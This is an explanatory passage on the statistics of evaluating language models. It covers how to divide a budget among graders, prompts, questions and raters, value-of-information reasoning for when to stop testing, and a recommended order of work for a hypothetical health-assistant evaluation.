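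The safety benchmark was AILuminate, and its 141 items were four systems' responses to 36 prompts. About 94% of the responses were clearly safe, and graders disagreed mostly about the rest. Graders and their interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance of the average score. Messing dropped each grader in turn to check that one unusual grader wasn't responsible, and the share stayed between 68% and 83%.

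He then projected the standard error and cost of 360 possible designs. Compared with one grader and one prompt, using three of each on the same 141 responses cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as the starting design and reduced the error by only another 5%. Beyond about 1,000 calls to the models, extra spending reduced the error very little. Within the original budget, an evaluator could still cut the error by 9% by using fewer items and more graders.

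On MMLU, questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. Messing compared three ways of allocating the same number of calls and measured each one's error relative to the accuracy computed from the answer key. Asking every question three times was the worst, with 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of the plan based on the design study. Asking as many different questions as possible worked well until the 200 available questions ran out, after which the error stopped falling. The design-study plan also added questions first, but then varied the prompts, and at large budgets it had about half the error of the plan that only added questions.

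The first purchase should therefore be graders for the safety benchmark and questions for MMLU.

Messing also tested how often ordinary 95% intervals contain their target, using 4,676 contests from Chatbot Arena. The target was the combined average across three graders and five prompts. Intervals based on one grader and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 contests, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. In the health example, the usual interval for one grader would contain the average over all such graders only about 41% of the time with 400 questions and 14% with 4,000.

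These intervals concern agreement with a panel of graders, which could itself be wrong. But Messing found that averaging over graders and prompts raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% when the graders gave ratings. When they picked a winner directly, the gain was only 1.3 points. Kohli's negative result is compatible with this, because he compared the panel with its best member. An evaluator with enough expert grades to identify the best grader may do better to use that grader alone, but without those grades, averaging protects against picking a bad one.

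### Prompts, models and runs

It is easy to overestimate the benefit of repeated runs because their ratings often agree so closely. Kishore (2026) demonstrates this with simulated data in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, a tutorial for language researchers. Each of three models rates 120 written requests five times with each of four prompt versions. For any one model and prompt, agreement among the five runs is .91 to .94, where 1 is perfect.

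Kishore then calculates the *generalizability coefficient*, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the requests when other prompts and models would have been equally acceptable:

| Prompts × models × runs | Ratings per request | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | .74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | .78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | .84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | .88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | .93 |
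| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | .94 |

Four ratings spread over two prompts and two models are more useful than five from one prompt and one model. Because Kishore chose the components himself, the table illustrates the method but is not evidence about real models. The coefficient ignores leniency that shifts every score equally, so it suits rankings, but the health developer's claim about an absolute level needs the full standard error.

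The tutorial also shows that a small pilot gives an imprecise estimate of how much graders vary in leniency. With three models, the estimated variance was 0.077, but its 95% interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. The health developer's pilot has the same weakness because it used only four graders. Its component of 0.004 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.001 to 0.056, so the 3.5 points are a rough guide. The choice of how to spend the budget is less sensitive to this imprecision. In Messing's main simulations, the design study always identified the most useful change.

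### More items or more raters per item

When people do the rating, the developer has to choose between more items and more opinions on each. If every item has different raters, the earlier formula for repeated answers, $(B+W/K)/N$, still gives the variance of the average score. $B$ is again the variance between items, but $K$ is now the number of raters for each of the $N$ items, and $W$ is the variance between them. A budget of $C$ ratings means $N=C/K$, so the variance becomes

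$$\frac{BK+W}{C}.$$

For a fixed number of ratings, the variance of the mean score grows with the number of raters per item, $K$, so one rater per item is best. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) likewise found in practice that rating each document once gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice.

A second rater is worth paying for only if items are expensive relative to ratings. If an item costs $a$ and a rating costs $b$, then $a/b$ must exceed $2B/W$. With the pilot's figures, an item (a question and its answer) would have to cost about three times as much as a rating.

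The best split also changes when the target isn't an average. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated comparisons between two systems from datasets in which many people had rated each item. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure of performance, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) write that more items help when the measure is agreement with the majority vote, and more raters help when it is how well a system matches the whole range of opinion. In the health example, more raters would help the developer estimate how contested each frank answer is.

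The rule about majority votes has exceptions. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, found that one rater per item was best for majority-vote accuracy on a set of social media comments, but 40 were best on the DICES conversations. When they accounted for the same people rating many items, the number of ratings needed for majority-vote accuracy on the social media comments rose from 500 to 2,500. A harsh rater affects every item they mark, just as a lenient model grader does, so spreading the work over more people helps. If 40 physicians each marked ten of the health answers and varied as much as the model graders, the standard error would be 2.1 points.

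These simulations probably understate the need for items. They create the worse system by randomly changing a fixed share of the ratings, so it is worse by about the same amount on every item. Real systems differ more on some items than on others, and only adding items averages out that variation. For one measure on DICES, the smallest sufficient budget was 1,000 ratings, with 100 raters for each of ten conversations, but ten items would be a poor basis for choosing between two health assistants.

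### Paying only for evidence that could change the decision

*Value of information* is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. A smaller standard error therefore has no such value to someone who would make the same decision anyway.

Suppose the developer would gain $100,000 by releasing the assistant if the claim of at least 80% is true, and lose $200,000 if it is false. They think there is a 70% chance that it is true. Releasing now is worth $0.7\times100{,}000-0.3\times200{,}000$, or $10,000 on average, which is slightly better than not releasing, worth zero. If the developer could learn the truth first, they would release only when the claim was true, which is worth $70,000 on average. The $60,000 difference is the *expected value of perfect information*. *Value of Information* (2017) points out that no study can be expected to add more than this.

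Real studies are imperfect. Say an audit by physicians gives the right verdict 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. The developer would release only after a favourable verdict, so the average result would be

$$0.7\times0.9\times100{,}000-0.3\times0.1\times200{,}000=57{,}000$$

dollars. The audit therefore adds $47,000, and at a price of $20,000 it is a good purchase. Ten times as many questions for the same lenient grader might give the right verdict only 60% of the time, which would add $8,000.

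If the developer had started out 90% sure of the claim, the extra questions would be worth nothing, because releasing would still be the better choice even after an unfavourable verdict. The audit would be worth $9,000, less than it costs. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* also describes the value of learning just one unknown, such as the grader's error rate. An evaluator can use this value to decide what to investigate first.

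Many evaluators cannot assign probabilities and monetary values to their uncertainties, but they can still check whether any plausible result would change their choice. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, turn this into a test for a company that assigns models to different kinds of work under a fixed budget. They find the best assignment using the current scores. Then they lower the scores of the chosen models and raise those of the alternatives as far as the evidence allows, and solve the problem again. If the best assignment stays the same, the company can stop measuring. Otherwise, it should study the models whose assignments changed.

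If two versions of the health assistant score 88% and 84%, the choice between them is settled when the possible errors in the two scores add up to no more than 4 points. A grader's leniency matters only if it raises one version's score more than the other's. Khosravi and Huo found that, with grader errors as large as those they measured in real data, this test settled the choice in only 1 of 210 cases. Having the same grader mark new random samples of work could not reduce that uncertainty.

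Other researchers design evaluations that account for the cost of testing. *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices* (2026) uses a running calculation of costs and benefits to decide which set-up to test next and when to stop. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) also proposes a stopping rule, and examines whether current evaluations, with hundreds of tasks and repeated runs, use more computation than their conclusions require.

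### What the calculation leaves out

A design study cannot measure a bias that all the graders share, because it estimates grader error only from the differences between graders. The health grader's score was 4 points too high. If every available grader were equally lenient, using an unlimited number of them on the 400 questions would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points, but the score would still be 4 points too high. Kishore built such a bias into his simulation by making all three models favour longer answers. The combined scores still met the usual standards for agreement with human raters, and he detected the bias only by checking whether the gap between model and human scores grew with answer length.

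*An undefined target quantity* leaves the formula with nothing to estimate. If "where needed" has two readings, the developer could run a pilot for each and get two sets of components, but neither pilot would show which reading to use.

The developer can't settle *a choice between values* by waiting for a result. They can calculate whether the choice matters, as it does for the frank answers, but not whose standard should count.

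### An order of work

These gaps suggest doing first whatever the calculation takes for granted:

1. Define the target quantity, and have someone with the authority to do so decide whose standard applies.
2. Repair unclear wording and check the answer key.
3. Have experts mark a small random sample, to look for errors that the graders share.
4. Run a small pilot and estimate the variance components.
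5. Buy whatever reduces the standard error most for its cost.
6. Stop when no affordable result would change the decision.

Each step can invalidate the work of later steps if those are done first. If the developer rewrites the rubric after the pilot, the graders may disagree less, and the components estimated from the pilot no longer apply. If experts then find that every grader misses dangerous doses, the extra graders were a waste of money.

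A mistake in Messing's MMLU experiment shows the danger of calculating how to divide a budget before checking for faults. One of his five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of the replies. He excluded that prompt. If he had marked the cut-off replies as wrong, prompt wording would have accounted for 70% of the variance instead of 2.7%, and the design study would have recommended averaging over more prompts when the right remedy was to fix the faulty one. But a pilot can also reveal such a fault. A surprisingly large variance component is a reason to read the responses before spending the budget, and sometimes to return to the second step.

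The order fails when cheap evidence could settle the decision under every definition. Suppose a different assistant passes only 45 of 100 questions, even under the most lenient reading of the rubric and the most permissive standard. The 95% interval is 36% to 55%, far below the claimed 80%. If 80 of the answers were acceptable, the grader would have wrongly failed at least 35 of the 55, and a physician could rule that out by reading 20 of the failed answers. A developer who followed the list would spend months on definitions and committees before learning that the assistant was far from good enough.

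The developer is better off starting with a small, rough run, marked once under the strictest combination of readings and standards and once under the most lenient. They need the full sequence only if the decision is still open, and can then skip any dispute that wouldn't affect it. Seeing the rough results before choosing a reading could tempt them to pick the one that favours the assistant. To limit that temptation, they can write down in advance which results would end the work, leave the choice of reading to someone who hasn't seen the scores, and use new questions for the final test.
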